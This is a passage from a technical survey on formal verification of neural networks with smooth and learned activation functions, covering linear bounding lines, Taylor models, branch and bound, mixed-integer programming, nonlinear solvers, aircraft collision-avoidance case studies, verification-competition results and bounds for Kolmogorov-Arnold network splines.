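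The DeepPoly method of Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*) uses a simpler rule. On an interval that crosses zero, both bounding lines take the smaller of the curve's two end slopes. The lower line meets the curve at the left end of the interval, and the upper line meets it at the right end. On the interval from −1 to 2, tanh has slope 0.420 at the left end and 0.071 at the right, so both lines have slope 0.071. They are valid bounds because tanh is at least that steep throughout the interval. The rule requires no search, but its lines enclose an area of about 4.5, compared with 1.1 for the tangent lines.

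### Carrying the lines back to the inputs

Here is a network with two inputs and two tanh neurons:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tanh(x_1+x_2)+\tanh(x_1-x_2), \qquad 0\le x_1\le1,\quad -1\le x_2\le1.$$

Suppose its output must stay above −0.5. Both pre-activations range from −1 to 2, so the lines above apply to both neurons. Plain intervals put each tanh at −0.762 or more and the sum at −1.523 or more, which does not prove the requirement. Adding the two lower lines gives

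$$f\;\ge\;0.582(x_1+x_2)+0.582(x_1-x_2)-0.400\;=\;1.164x_1-0.400\;\ge\;-0.400,$$

which does prove it. The improvement comes from $x_2$, which cancels out when the formula returns to the inputs. The upper lines give $f\le1.632x_1+0.110\le1.742$ in the same way.

| Method | Lower bound on $f$ | Upper bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −1.523 | 1.928 |
| DeepPoly lines | −1.382 | 1.787 |
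| Tangent lines | −0.400 | 1.742 |
| True range | 0 | 1.523 |

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each activation function in the last hidden layer with a line, multiplies by the weights of that layer, and repeats until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each neuron with a negative one. The result is a single linear function of the inputs, which takes its largest value at a corner of the box.

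Each line depends on the interval of its neuron's pre-activation, so the verifier has to bound the earlier layers first, using the same procedure. The number of steps therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. The method is still fast. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan took only about 20% longer to bound than networks with ReLU.

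Backward propagation also helps when the requirement compares two outputs. In a small ReLU network from Singh and colleagues, one output must always exceed the other. Subtracting the two outputs' separate ranges puts the difference between −1 and 5.5, which doesn't prove the requirement because the range includes negative values. Propagating the difference back to the inputs narrows the range to between 1 and 4, which does prove it. The emergency braking network of Grimm and his co-authors had the same kind of requirement, and their first test failed because it compared separate ranges.

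Linear bounds aren't always tighter than interval bounds. The two-tanh network in the introduction has weights of 2,000, and its pre-activations range over about 2,000 units. Intervals give a lower bound of −1 on its output, while tangent lines give −1.007. A straight line fits tanh poorly over so wide a range because the curve rises mostly within a few units of zero. A verifier can keep the better of the two bounds, but here neither shows that the output stays above −0.5. The remedy is to split the inputs into smaller boxes, as the next section describes.

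More lines per neuron would fit the curve more closely, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that one can keep adding faces to the region around a sigmoid. But if every neuron has two lower lines, a sum over $p$ neurons with positive weights has $2^p$ possible lower bounds during the backward pass, which is why Singh and colleagues kept only one lower line per neuron. *PRIMA* (2021) instead bounds small groups of neurons jointly. For three tanh or sigmoid neurons, its approximate method takes about 10 milliseconds, while computing the exact convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points, can take minutes.

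### Taylor models

A Taylor model replaces the two lines with one polynomial and an interval that covers the error. Around a centre $c$,

$$\varphi(x)\in\varphi(c)+\varphi'(c)(x-c)+\dots+\frac{\varphi^{(n)}(c)}{n!}(x-c)^n+R,$$

where $R$ is an interval that contains

$$\frac{\varphi^{(n+1)}(\xi)}{(n+1)!}(x-c)^{n+1}$$

for every $x$ and $\xi$ in $[l,u]$. Taylor's theorem guarantees that the true error has this form for some $\xi$, so a bound on the next derivative is enough to make the enclosure sound.

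Whether a higher degree helps depends on the width of the interval. For tanh, with the centre at 0.5, the remainder $R$ has these widths:

| Interval | Degree 1 | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0038 | 0.0003 |
| −1 to 2 | 1.73 | 2.25 |

A parabola has less than a tenth of the line's error on the narrow interval but more error than the line on the wide one, where both remainders are at least as wide as tanh's whole range there. Taylor models therefore suit problems where the intervals are already small, such as following a controlled system through many short time steps.

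To pass a Taylor model through a layer, a verifier substitutes the polynomials of the previous layer, multiplies out, and moves every term above a chosen degree into the remainder. This preserves nonlinear relationships between neurons that linear bounds do not capture. However, the polynomials can be large. With six inputs and degree 3, each neuron's polynomial has 84 coefficients.

CROWN also allows a parabola as a bound on one side of the curve. Parabolas on both sides can make the final maximisation non-convex, so Zhang and colleagues paired a parabola with a straight line in a way that keeps it convex.

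### Which lines are tightest?

For each neuron, many verifiers choose the pair of lines that encloses the least area, which minimizes the average gap between the lines. This choice does not always give the best bound on the network's output, as the example network shows.

The area between two straight lines over an interval equals the interval's width times the gap between the lines at its midpoint, so the valid upper line that encloses the least area is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 2, that line is the tangent at 0.5. Using it at both neurons gives an upper bound of 1.711 on the output. But the output is greatest when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, where both pre-activations equal 1. Using the tangent at 1 instead gives an upper bound of 1.523, the true maximum, even though this tangent encloses 24% more area.

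*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) therefore defines the tightest lines as those that give the most precise output range for the whole network. Finding them requires optimising over all the neurons at once. The best lines also depend on the requirement, since those that are best for an upper bound may be poor for a lower bound.

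α-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, tackles this problem by gradient descent. It starts with reasonable lines and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the output bound. Every adjusted line must still be valid, which used to require a separate hand-made derivation for each activation function. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace these derivations with one rule, in a method called SLiR. For any slope $m$, the upper line is $mx+b(m)$, with

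$$b(m)=\max_{x\in[l,u]}\bigl(\varphi(x)-mx\bigr).$$

The rule chooses the lowest line of slope $m$ that still covers the curve between $l$ and $u$. Its intercept is the maximum of the activation function minus $mx$ on that interval, and the minimum gives the intercept of the lower line. For tanh, the maximum can occur only at $l$, at $u$, or where the curve's slope equals $m$, which is at $x=\pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-m}$. With $m=0.42$ on the interval from −1 to 2, the candidates are −1, 2 and approximately ±1. The largest value of $\tanh x-0.42x$ among them is 0.3416, so the upper line is $0.42x+0.3416$, which is almost exactly the tangent at 1.

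For functions with no convenient formula for the candidates, SLiR first encloses the curve from above and below with short line segments that need not join. It evaluates the function at sample points and uses a limit on the function's steepness to bound how much its value can change between them. SLiR builds this enclosure only once, before gradient descent begins, so each later change of slope takes little computation.

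Kern and colleagues also prove that some slopes are never worth trying. On the interval from −1 to 2, the useful slopes for tanh run from 0.071 to 0.816 for the upper line and from 0.420 to 0.582 for the lower line. DeepPoly's lower line has slope 0.071, which is below the useful range, so another valid line is closer to tanh everywhere except at the left end, where the two lines meet.

Even the best lines cannot prove a lower bound above −0.398 in the example, although the true minimum is 0. At $x_1=x_2=0$, both neurons receive 0, where no valid lower line for tanh on this interval is higher than −0.199. In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) use adjustable lines that rotate around the curve to reach the corresponding limit for sigmoid, which is the tightest convex enclosure of each neuron taken separately.

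### How much the choice matters in practice

Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on image classifiers, testing whether small changes to an image's pixels could alter the network's classification. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which each method proved that no such change would alter the classification, before and after optimising the lines. The third column gives the number of images for which an attack program found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove.

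| Network | Images | No attack found | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 6 layers of 500 | Digits | not given | 10, then 20 | 16, then 21 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 500 | Digits | not given | 27, then 33 | 29, then 33 |
| GELU, convolutional | Digits | 92 | 64, then 70 | 72, then 75 |
| SiLU, convolutional | Digits | 86 | 34, then 47 | 76, then 76 |
| GELU, convolutional | Photographs | 60 | 11, then 14 | 20, then 21 |
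| SiLU, convolutional | Photographs | 61 | 2, then 5 | 23, then 23 |

For tanh and sigmoid, where α-CROWN has carefully designed lines, optimisation almost removes the difference between the methods. Optimisation doubles α-CROWN's count for tanh, which supports the case against simply minimising area. For SiLU, SLiR's initial lines already have small areas, and optimisation adds nothing. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* reports that its new lines for GELU were much tighter than α-CROWN's before optimisation, but that the difference was minimal afterwards.

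Optimisation is also slow. On the tanh network, SLiR took 201 seconds in total with its initial lines and 4,953 seconds with optimised ones, while α-CROWN took 19 and 3,579 seconds. Better lines alone also leave many cases undecided. For 38 of the 61 photographs in the SiLU test, SLiR found no proof and the attack found no counterexample.

These classifiers have thousands of neurons and hundreds or thousands of inputs, far more than a typical neural controller. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) tests linear bounds on a problem closer to control. Its tanh networks describe regions in which a system can remain safe. The proof needs bounds on each network's slope as well as its output, so the method also encloses the derivative of tanh between lines. It uses degree-1 Taylor models for the equations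 of motion. On two networks with two layers of 64 neurons, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a solver based on the δ-decision procedures described earlier, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method also handled a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, where dReal ran out of time. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and used about three million small regions.

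One of the formulas that Vertovec and colleagues print is wrong. For intervals that cross zero, they give the tangent at the left end as the lower bound for tanh. This works on the interval from −1 to 2, but on the interval from −0.5 to 3 the tangent reaches 2.29 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.995. It can also fail on smaller intervals. From −0.1 to 0.3, the tangent ends at 0.296 and tanh at 0.291. If the released software uses this formula, any result that depends on an interval where the formula fails is not a proof until someone repeats it with a valid bound.

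The shifting rule of Kern and colleagues prevents this mistake because it computes the offset from the curve itself. Given a slope of 0.786 on the interval from −0.5 to 3, it lowers the line to $0.786x-1.363$, which is loose but valid. The rule also leaves less to derive by hand. For the activation functions that both tools support, SLiR's relaxations take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 for α-CROWN's.

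## How do the bounds become a proof about a whole network?

If a verifier's bound on the network's output satisfies the requirement, the proof is complete. Otherwise, either the network violates the requirement or the bound is too loose. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, an input that shows the network violates the requirement. If the search finds nothing, the verifier needs a tighter analysis. The main options are to split the problem into smaller cases, encode it for an integer-programming solver, or give it to a solver that handles nonlinear equations directly.

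### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The simplest version splits the input set. It works well on the network from the introduction,

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\tanh(2000x-1008)-\tfrac12\tanh(2000x-1012),$$

whose output must stay above −0.5 for $x$ between 0 and 1. Over the whole interval, the bounds in the previous section could not prove this. But suppose the verifier splits the interval at 0.505. To the left of the split, the first tanh is at least −1 and the second is at most −0.964, so the output is at least −0.018. To the right, the first tanh is at least 0.964 and the second is at most 1, which gives the same bound. A single split completes the proof.

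The number of splits needed depends on where the verifier makes them. A verifier that always cuts intervals in half needs nine splits to prove the same requirement, because it has to close in on the narrow region around 0.505 where both neurons change.

Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. With six inputs, halving every range once gives 64 boxes, and halving again gives 4,096. For image classifiers, which have far more inputs, verifiers usually split the neurons instead.

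### Splitting a neuron

The verifier splits a neuron by choosing a point inside its pre-activation interval and treating the values on each side as separate cases. The bounding lines fit the curve better on the shorter intervals. The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, because the function is exactly linear on each side. A smooth activation function never becomes linear, so some error remains, and the verifier may have to split the same neuron repeatedly.

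The two-input network from the previous section shows how a split works:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tanh(z_1)+\tanh(z_2), \qquad z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-x_2,$$

with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. Both pre-activations range from −1 to 2. Without splitting, no choice of lines proves a lower bound above −0.398. Suppose the output must stay above −0.3, and the verifier splits $z_1$ at zero.

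- **$z_1\ge0$.** The secant is a valid lower line here, which gives $\tanh z_1\ge0.482z_1$. For the second neuron, a valid lower line with the same slope is $0.482z_2-0.283$. Adding the two gives $f\ge0.964x_1-0.283\ge-0.283$.
- **$z_1\le0$.** Since $x_1$ is never negative, $x_2$ cannot be positive, so $z_2\ge0$. The two neurons swap roles, and the bound is again −0.283.

Both cases satisfy the requirement, so the proof is complete.

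The output is at least 0, but splitting would never prove this. The output is exactly 0 wherever $x_1=0$, and after any number of splits the lower lines still fall slightly below the curves somewhere along that edge. Exact ties like this also make decidability difficult.

Branch and bound is sound for any activation function with valid bounds. For ReLU, it is also complete if the verifier solves the linear problem in each case exactly. For smooth functions, it can settle any property except a tie if it keeps narrowing all the relevant intervals and has enough time.

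### How GenBaB chooses its splits

Most early work on branch and bound for neural networks concerned ReLU. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extend it to other functions with a method called GenBaB. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that adds branch and bound to the adjustable lines of α-CROWN. If linear bounds alone fail to prove a property, GenBaB puts the problem in a pool and repeats four steps:

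1. Take a case from the pool.
2. Choose a neuron and a point at which to split it.
3. Bound the output in both new cases.
4. Discard the cases that are now proved and return the others to the pool.

The proof is complete when the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

After each split, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it split, to save time. It adds the new condition, such as $z_1\le0$, to the bound calculation as a term with an adjustable weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The hand calculation above also updated the interval of $z_2$ in the second case. Without that update, the bound would stay at −0.398, and GenBaB would have to split $z_2$ at zero as well.

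GenBaB estimates the output bound that each possible split would produce and splits the neuron with the most promising estimate, because calculating every bound in full would take too long. During the first attempt at a proof, it stores two linear functions of the inputs that bound each neuron's pre-activation. Splitting a neuron changes only the lines that bound the activation functions it feeds. GenBaB therefore recalculates the output bound back to that neuron, then uses the stored functions to skip the layers between it and the inputs. An older method for ReLU networks discards some of the linear terms instead of carrying them back to the inputs, which makes its estimates less accurate.

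**Where to split it.** For a pre-activation between $l$ and $u$, GenBaB looks for the point $p$ that minimises the total area between the bounding lines:

$$\int_l^p\bigl(U_1(x)-L_1(x)\bigr)\,dx+\int_p^u\bigl(U_2(x)-L_2(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

Here $U_1$ and $L_1$ are the upper and lower lines to the left of $p$, and $U_2$ and $L_2$ are those to the right. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 2, the smallest areas are:

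| Split | Total area |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 |
| At 0 | 0.64 |
| At the midpoint, 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Near 0.87, the best point | 0.25 |

GenBaB solves this problem in advance for a grid of values of $l$ and $u$ and stores the answers in a table. During verification, it uses the entry for the closest pair, or the midpoint if that entry doesn't give a valid split. It builds the table only once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 55 for tanh, 82 for GELU and 112 for sine. A poor entry can slow the proof down but can't make it unsound, because the two cases cover the whole interval wherever the split falls.

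The point with the smallest area isn't always best for the network. In the two-input example, splitting $z_1$ at 0.87 leaves the output bound at −0.398, while splitting it at 0 raises the bound to −0.283. The area measures how well the lines fit one neuron but doesn't account for how that neuron combines with the others.

### What splitting gains

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks that classify small colour photographs. They tried to prove that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range would not alter the classification. They removed photographs for which basic linear bounds already proved this or an attack found a counterexample, then kept 100 for each network. The table gives the number proved within 300 seconds each. "Simple splitting" chooses neurons with an adapted version of the older ReLU method and always splits at the midpoint.

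| Activation function | Layers × neurons | No splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Choosing the right neuron accounts for most of the improvement over simple splitting. On the smaller sine network, the new way of choosing neurons raised the count from 9 to 56, and the table of split points added four more. The table mattered more on the smaller GELU network, where the new way of choosing neurons raised the count from 64 to 74 and the table raised it to 82.

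The gains shrink as networks get wider or deeper. Splitting gained nothing on some networks that classify handwritten digits. For example, the count stayed at 62 out of a possible 92 for a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose because these networks had not been trained to resist small input changes.

### Mixed-integer programming

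A mixed-integer linear program minimises or maximises a linear formula under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly. Suppose $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, where $v$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. The encoding adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge v,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\le v-l(1-a).$$

If $a=1$, the constraints force $y=v$ and the neuron is on. If $a=0$, they force $y=0$ and the neuron is off. A solver then searches for the smallest or largest output, using its own form of branch and bound on the values of $a$.

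*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weighted combination of ReLUs can represent any continuous function made of straight pieces. The same encoding therefore works for leaky ReLU, whose negative half has a small slope, and for hard tanh, which equals $x$ between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range.

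A smooth activation function first needs a piecewise affine abstraction, which consists of straight pieces and a proved limit on the error. In the two-input example, two pieces are enough:

$$p(z)=0.8z-0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1.1).$$

This function rises with slope 0.8 until $z=1.1$ and then stays at 0.88. Between −1 and 2, it differs from tanh by at most 0.085. The encoding needs one binary variable per neuron. The minimum of $p(z_1)+p(z_2)$ is 0, so the output of the real network is at least $0-2\times0.085=-0.17$. This bound also proves the requirement of −0.3, and it is tighter than the bound from the single split.

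The choice of pieces affects the result. Hard tanh differs from tanh by up to 0.238 on this interval, so using it would prove only that the output is at least −0.477. According to Schwartz and colleagues, up to five pieces approximate sigmoid or tanh well, but learned splines need more, and placing the pieces well is a separate problem.

Mixed-integer programming is sound and complete for activation functions made of straight pieces, assuming exact arithmetic. For smooth functions, it is sound if the program includes the approximation error, but it is incomplete for any fixed set of pieces. If the result is inconclusive, the engineer may need to use more pieces and run the solver again.

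Another exact method for activation functions made of straight pieces tracks the set of possible values through the network and splits that set wherever it crosses a kink. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) applies this method to leaky ReLU, hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step. The method is complete, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper also describes a faster version that keeps a single, larger set but is not complete.

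### Solvers for nonlinear constraints

A satisfiability solver looks for values that meet a list of conditions. To verify a network, an engineer lists its equations, the limits on its inputs and the opposite of the requirement. If the solver proves that no values meet all the conditions, the network satisfies the requirement.

The solver iSAT accepts logical combinations of linear and nonlinear constraints, including functions such as the exponential. In 2021, Moradkhani and Fränzle proposed using it for networks with activation functions other than ReLU. It and dReal, the δ-decision solver described earlier, repeatedly use each condition to narrow the possible range of every variable. In the two-input example, a violation would require $\tanh z_1+\tanh z_2\le-0.3$, and the ranges narrow as follows:

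1. Each tanh is at least −0.762, so the other can be at most 0.462. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are therefore at most 0.500.
2. Since $x_1\ge0$, these limits put $x_2$ between −0.500 and 0.500, so neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ can be below −0.500. Each tanh is then at least −0.463, which lowers the upper limit on $z_1$ and $z_2$ to 0.164.
3. The same reasoning lowers that limit again, to −0.138. But $z_1+z_2=2x_1$, which can't be negative, so no violation exists.

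This proof needs no splitting. On harder problems the narrowing stalls, and the solver splits a range and continues. In the example, if the requirement is that the output stays above 0, the narrowing stalls immediately and splitting cannot rule out an output of exactly 0. dReal would then report a possible violation within δ, while iSAT would stop at a minimum interval width and return an inconclusive result.

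Both solvers are designed to be sound when they report that no violation exists. On bounded inputs, dReal is also complete up to the margin δ for the standard smooth functions, although exact GELU requires support for the error function. However, in tests by Vertovec and colleagues, dReal took hundreds of times longer than linear bounds.

### Collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is a solver built for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

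The best-known test of Reluplex was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Systems in the ACAS X family choose advisories from a large table. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers compressed this table into neural networks to fit it on limited hardware. The ACAS Xu version has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. When Julian and colleagues used Reluplex to check networks for a similar, simplified system, they found thousands of cases in which the advisory was unsafe.

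Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also handles sigmoid, using a method that Haoze Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts with a rough straight-line enclosure of the sigmoid and looks for a violation. If the violation it finds isn't possible with the real sigmoid, Marabou tightens the enclosure around that point and tries again. The method is sound in principle but not complete. However, Shi and colleagues point out that one published result counts 96 images as proved for a network, even though an attack had left at most 92 provable.

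*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Marabou revealed unexpected behaviour in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Darren Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev analysed the network, which had learned by trial and error in simulation to keep at least 2,000 metres from another aircraft. Engineers had already tested it in flight with two small aeroplanes. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and a tanh output that sets a turn rate of up to three degrees per second in either direction.

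The version of Marabou they used did not support tanh, so they removed the final tanh and translated each limit on the turn rate into a limit on the tanh's input. For example, $3\tanh(z)>1.5$ is equivalent to $z>0.549$. The translation is exact apart from rounding because tanh always increases. This method would not remove tanh from the hidden layers, where the outputs of many neurons are combined.

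Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also found that the aircraft sometimes fails to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance, even though turning could have kept the distance from shrinking. The network behaved as expected in only one of six encounter scenarios. In another test, changing the inputs by 0.02 on their normalised scale switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. The researchers concluded that the training had rarely covered these critical situations.

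The positive result also has limits. Some of the network's inputs are related by a sine, which Marabou could not represent, so the researchers fixed the angle to the goal in each analysis. The proof therefore covers only the angles they chose, and only a single command rather than the whole encounter.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared problems with equally expensive hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck,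 which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The table shows the best results on selected problem sets. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Problem set | Nonlinear functions | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | ReLU | 80 of 80 |
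| Photographs, 138 million parameters | ReLU, maximum | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | ReLU | 160 of 200 |
| Digits with realistic distortions | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 of 72 |
| Databases and video streaming | ReLU, sigmoid | 194 of 194 |
| Power grid | ReLU, sigmoid, sine and cosine | 68 of 69 |
| Object detection | ReLU, sigmoid | 66 of 72 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The result for the network with 138 million parameters is less general than it looks, because some of its 18 problems allowed only a few pixels to change. The networks that sorted photographs into 100 classes had at most 3.8 million parameters, but 40 of their problems remained unsolved.

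The results for vision transformers, which combine several nonlinear operations, are harder to interpret. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples, so the set can't show whether ACT's additional proofs are correct.

None of the network types that Ladner and colleagues list uses only smooth activation functions. In the power-grid problems, for example, the network that makes the predictions uses ReLU, while the sigmoid, sine and cosine appear in the formulas that check its answers. High scores on these mixed problems are therefore weak evidence that a verifier can handle a controller with tanh or softplus in every hidden layer. The closest evidence comes from GenBaB's image tests, where the smallest networks have 400 hidden neurons and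 3,072 inputs. A controller with 96 neurons and six inputs is much smaller, but its proof may have to cover the full range of every input, while the image tests allow each pixel to change by only 1/255.

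## How are learned activation functions verified?

The verifiers described so far mostly use bounds worked out in advance for a short list of activation functions. For a learned activation function, a verifier has to derive the bounds from the trained coefficients, and one network may contain hundreds of different learned functions.

### Families of learned functions

Most learned activation functions are weighted sums of fixed basis functions,

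$$\varphi(x)=c_1B_1(x)+\dots+c_nB_n(x),$$

and training sets the coefficients $c_i$. Rational and tropical functions combine their coefficients differently.

| Family | How it builds a curve | What a verifier can use |
|---|---|---|
| B-spline | Adds bumps made of polynomial pieces, each zero outside a short interval | The coefficients bound the curve directly |
| Radial basis function | Adds bell curves with evenly spaced centres | Limits on the slope are easy to compute |
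| Chebyshev | Adds polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 when $x$ does | The sizes of the coefficients add up to a bound on that interval |
| Fourier | Adds sines and cosines | The same kind of bound holds everywhere |
| Rational | Divides one polynomial by another | Bounds exist only where the denominator is provably never zero |
| Tropical | Takes the largest of several straight lines | The curve already consists of straight pieces |

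Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim trained large networks with tropical functions of the form $\max(a_0,\,a_1+x,\dots,a_n+nx)$. Exact methods for ReLU networks can handle these functions without approximation error.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) use the most learned functions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, put one on every connection, and each node simply adds up what arrives:

$$y_j=\sum_i\varphi_{j,i}(x_i), \qquad \varphi(x)=w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x)+w_s\sum_k c_kB_k(x).$$

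The second formula describes a single connection as a combination of a SiLU term and a B-spline, usually cubic. A KAN with 50 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 4 nodes, and 5 outputs has $50\times8+8\times4+4\times5=452$ connections, each with its own curve. A conventional network of the same shape has 12 hidden neurons, which normally all use the same activation function.

Methods prepared for a fixed list of functions don't transfer well to such a network. The tangent and secant rules for tanh rely on its single inflection point at zero. A cubic spline with ten pieces can have ten inflection points, in different places on every connection. GenBaB took 55 seconds to build its table of split points for tanh, so 452 tables would take nearly seven hours. Kern et al.'s shifting rule should work in principle, because it needs only sample values and a limit on the slope, but their image tests used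 fixed functions.

### Bounding a spline by its coefficients

B-spline basis functions have two useful properties. They are never negative, and at every point inside the grid of knots they sum to one. If $c_{\max}$ is the largest coefficient, then

$$\varphi(x)=\sum_i c_iB_i(x)\;\le\;\sum_i c_{\max}B_i(x)=c_{\max}.$$

The first step replaces each coefficient with one at least as large, which can't reduce the sum because no $B_i(x)$ is negative. The second step holds because the basis functions sum to one. The same argument with the smallest coefficient gives the lower bound. A spline's value is therefore a weighted average of its coefficients, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest. Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2026) use this bound in *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* to help explain why KANs tolerate low-precision arithmetic.

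For a cubic spline with a single piece from 0 to 1 and repeated knots at both ends, the basis functions are

$$(1-x)^3,\quad 3x(1-x)^2,\quad 3x^2(1-x),\quad x^3.$$

The four cubic Bernstein polynomials are nonnegative on $[0,1]$ and sum to $((1-x)+x)^3=1$, so a spline written as a weighted sum of them stays between its smallest and largest coefficients. With the coefficients 0, 1, −1 and 0, the spline is $3x(1-x)(1-2x)$. The bound puts it between −1 and 1, but its true range is about −0.289 to 0.289.

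Adding knots tightens the bound without changing the curve. As *KANtize* (2026) explains, B-splines can represent every spline of their degree, so a curve with few pieces can also be written with more pieces. Each new coefficient is a weighted average of two neighbouring old ones, so the range of the coefficients cannot grow.

| Pieces | Coefficients | Proved range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | −1 to 1 |
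| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0, −0.375, −0.25, 0 | −0.375 to 0.375 |
| 8 | 11 coefficients | −0.305 to 0.305 |

Extra knots also help when the input covers only part of the grid. At any point, at most four cubic basis functions are nonzero. With four pieces, only the first four coefficients affect the curve when $x$ is between 0 and 0.25, which proves that the curve is never negative there.

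A verifier can also compute the exact range of a cubic spline. *Sprecher Networks* (2025) does this by evaluating the spline at the ends of the interval, at every knot inside it and at every turning point. The slope of a cubic piece is a quadratic, so each piece has at most two turning points. In the example, they are at 0.211 and 0.789. The coefficient bound is less precise, but it requires no equation solving and is easy to check.

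The coefficient bound has three limits:

- **It holds only inside the grid.** Hoang and his co-authors state it for any input, but past the last knots the basis functions no longer sum to one and the spline falls to zero. If every coefficient is 5, the curve equals 5 inside the grid and 0 far outside it. A verifier must either prove that the input stays inside or extend the range to include zero.
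- **It covers only the spline.** The SiLU term needs its own bound, and SiLU grows without limit as its input increases.
- **It doesn't apply directly to radial basis functions.** Bell curves of the form $e^{-((x-r_i)/h)^2}$, with centres $r_i$ a distance $h$ apart, sum to about 1.77 in the middle of the grid. If every coefficient is 1, the function is about 1.77 there.

### From one curve to the network

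Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) describe interval propagation for KANs in *KAN-Robust-Bench*. The lower bound for a node is the sum of the lowest values of its incoming curves, and the upper bound is the sum of the highest values. In the first layer, these bounds are exact if the inputs form a box and the range of each curve is exact, because each curve into a node takes a different input, so all of them can reach their lowest values, or their highest, at the same time. From the second layer on, the bounds usually become loose, as they do in other networks.

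Meymani and Razavi-Far obtain their certified results with a different method, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the KAN's outputs. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the KAN itself. Estimating the vote from samples also leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

### Replacing curves with straight pieces

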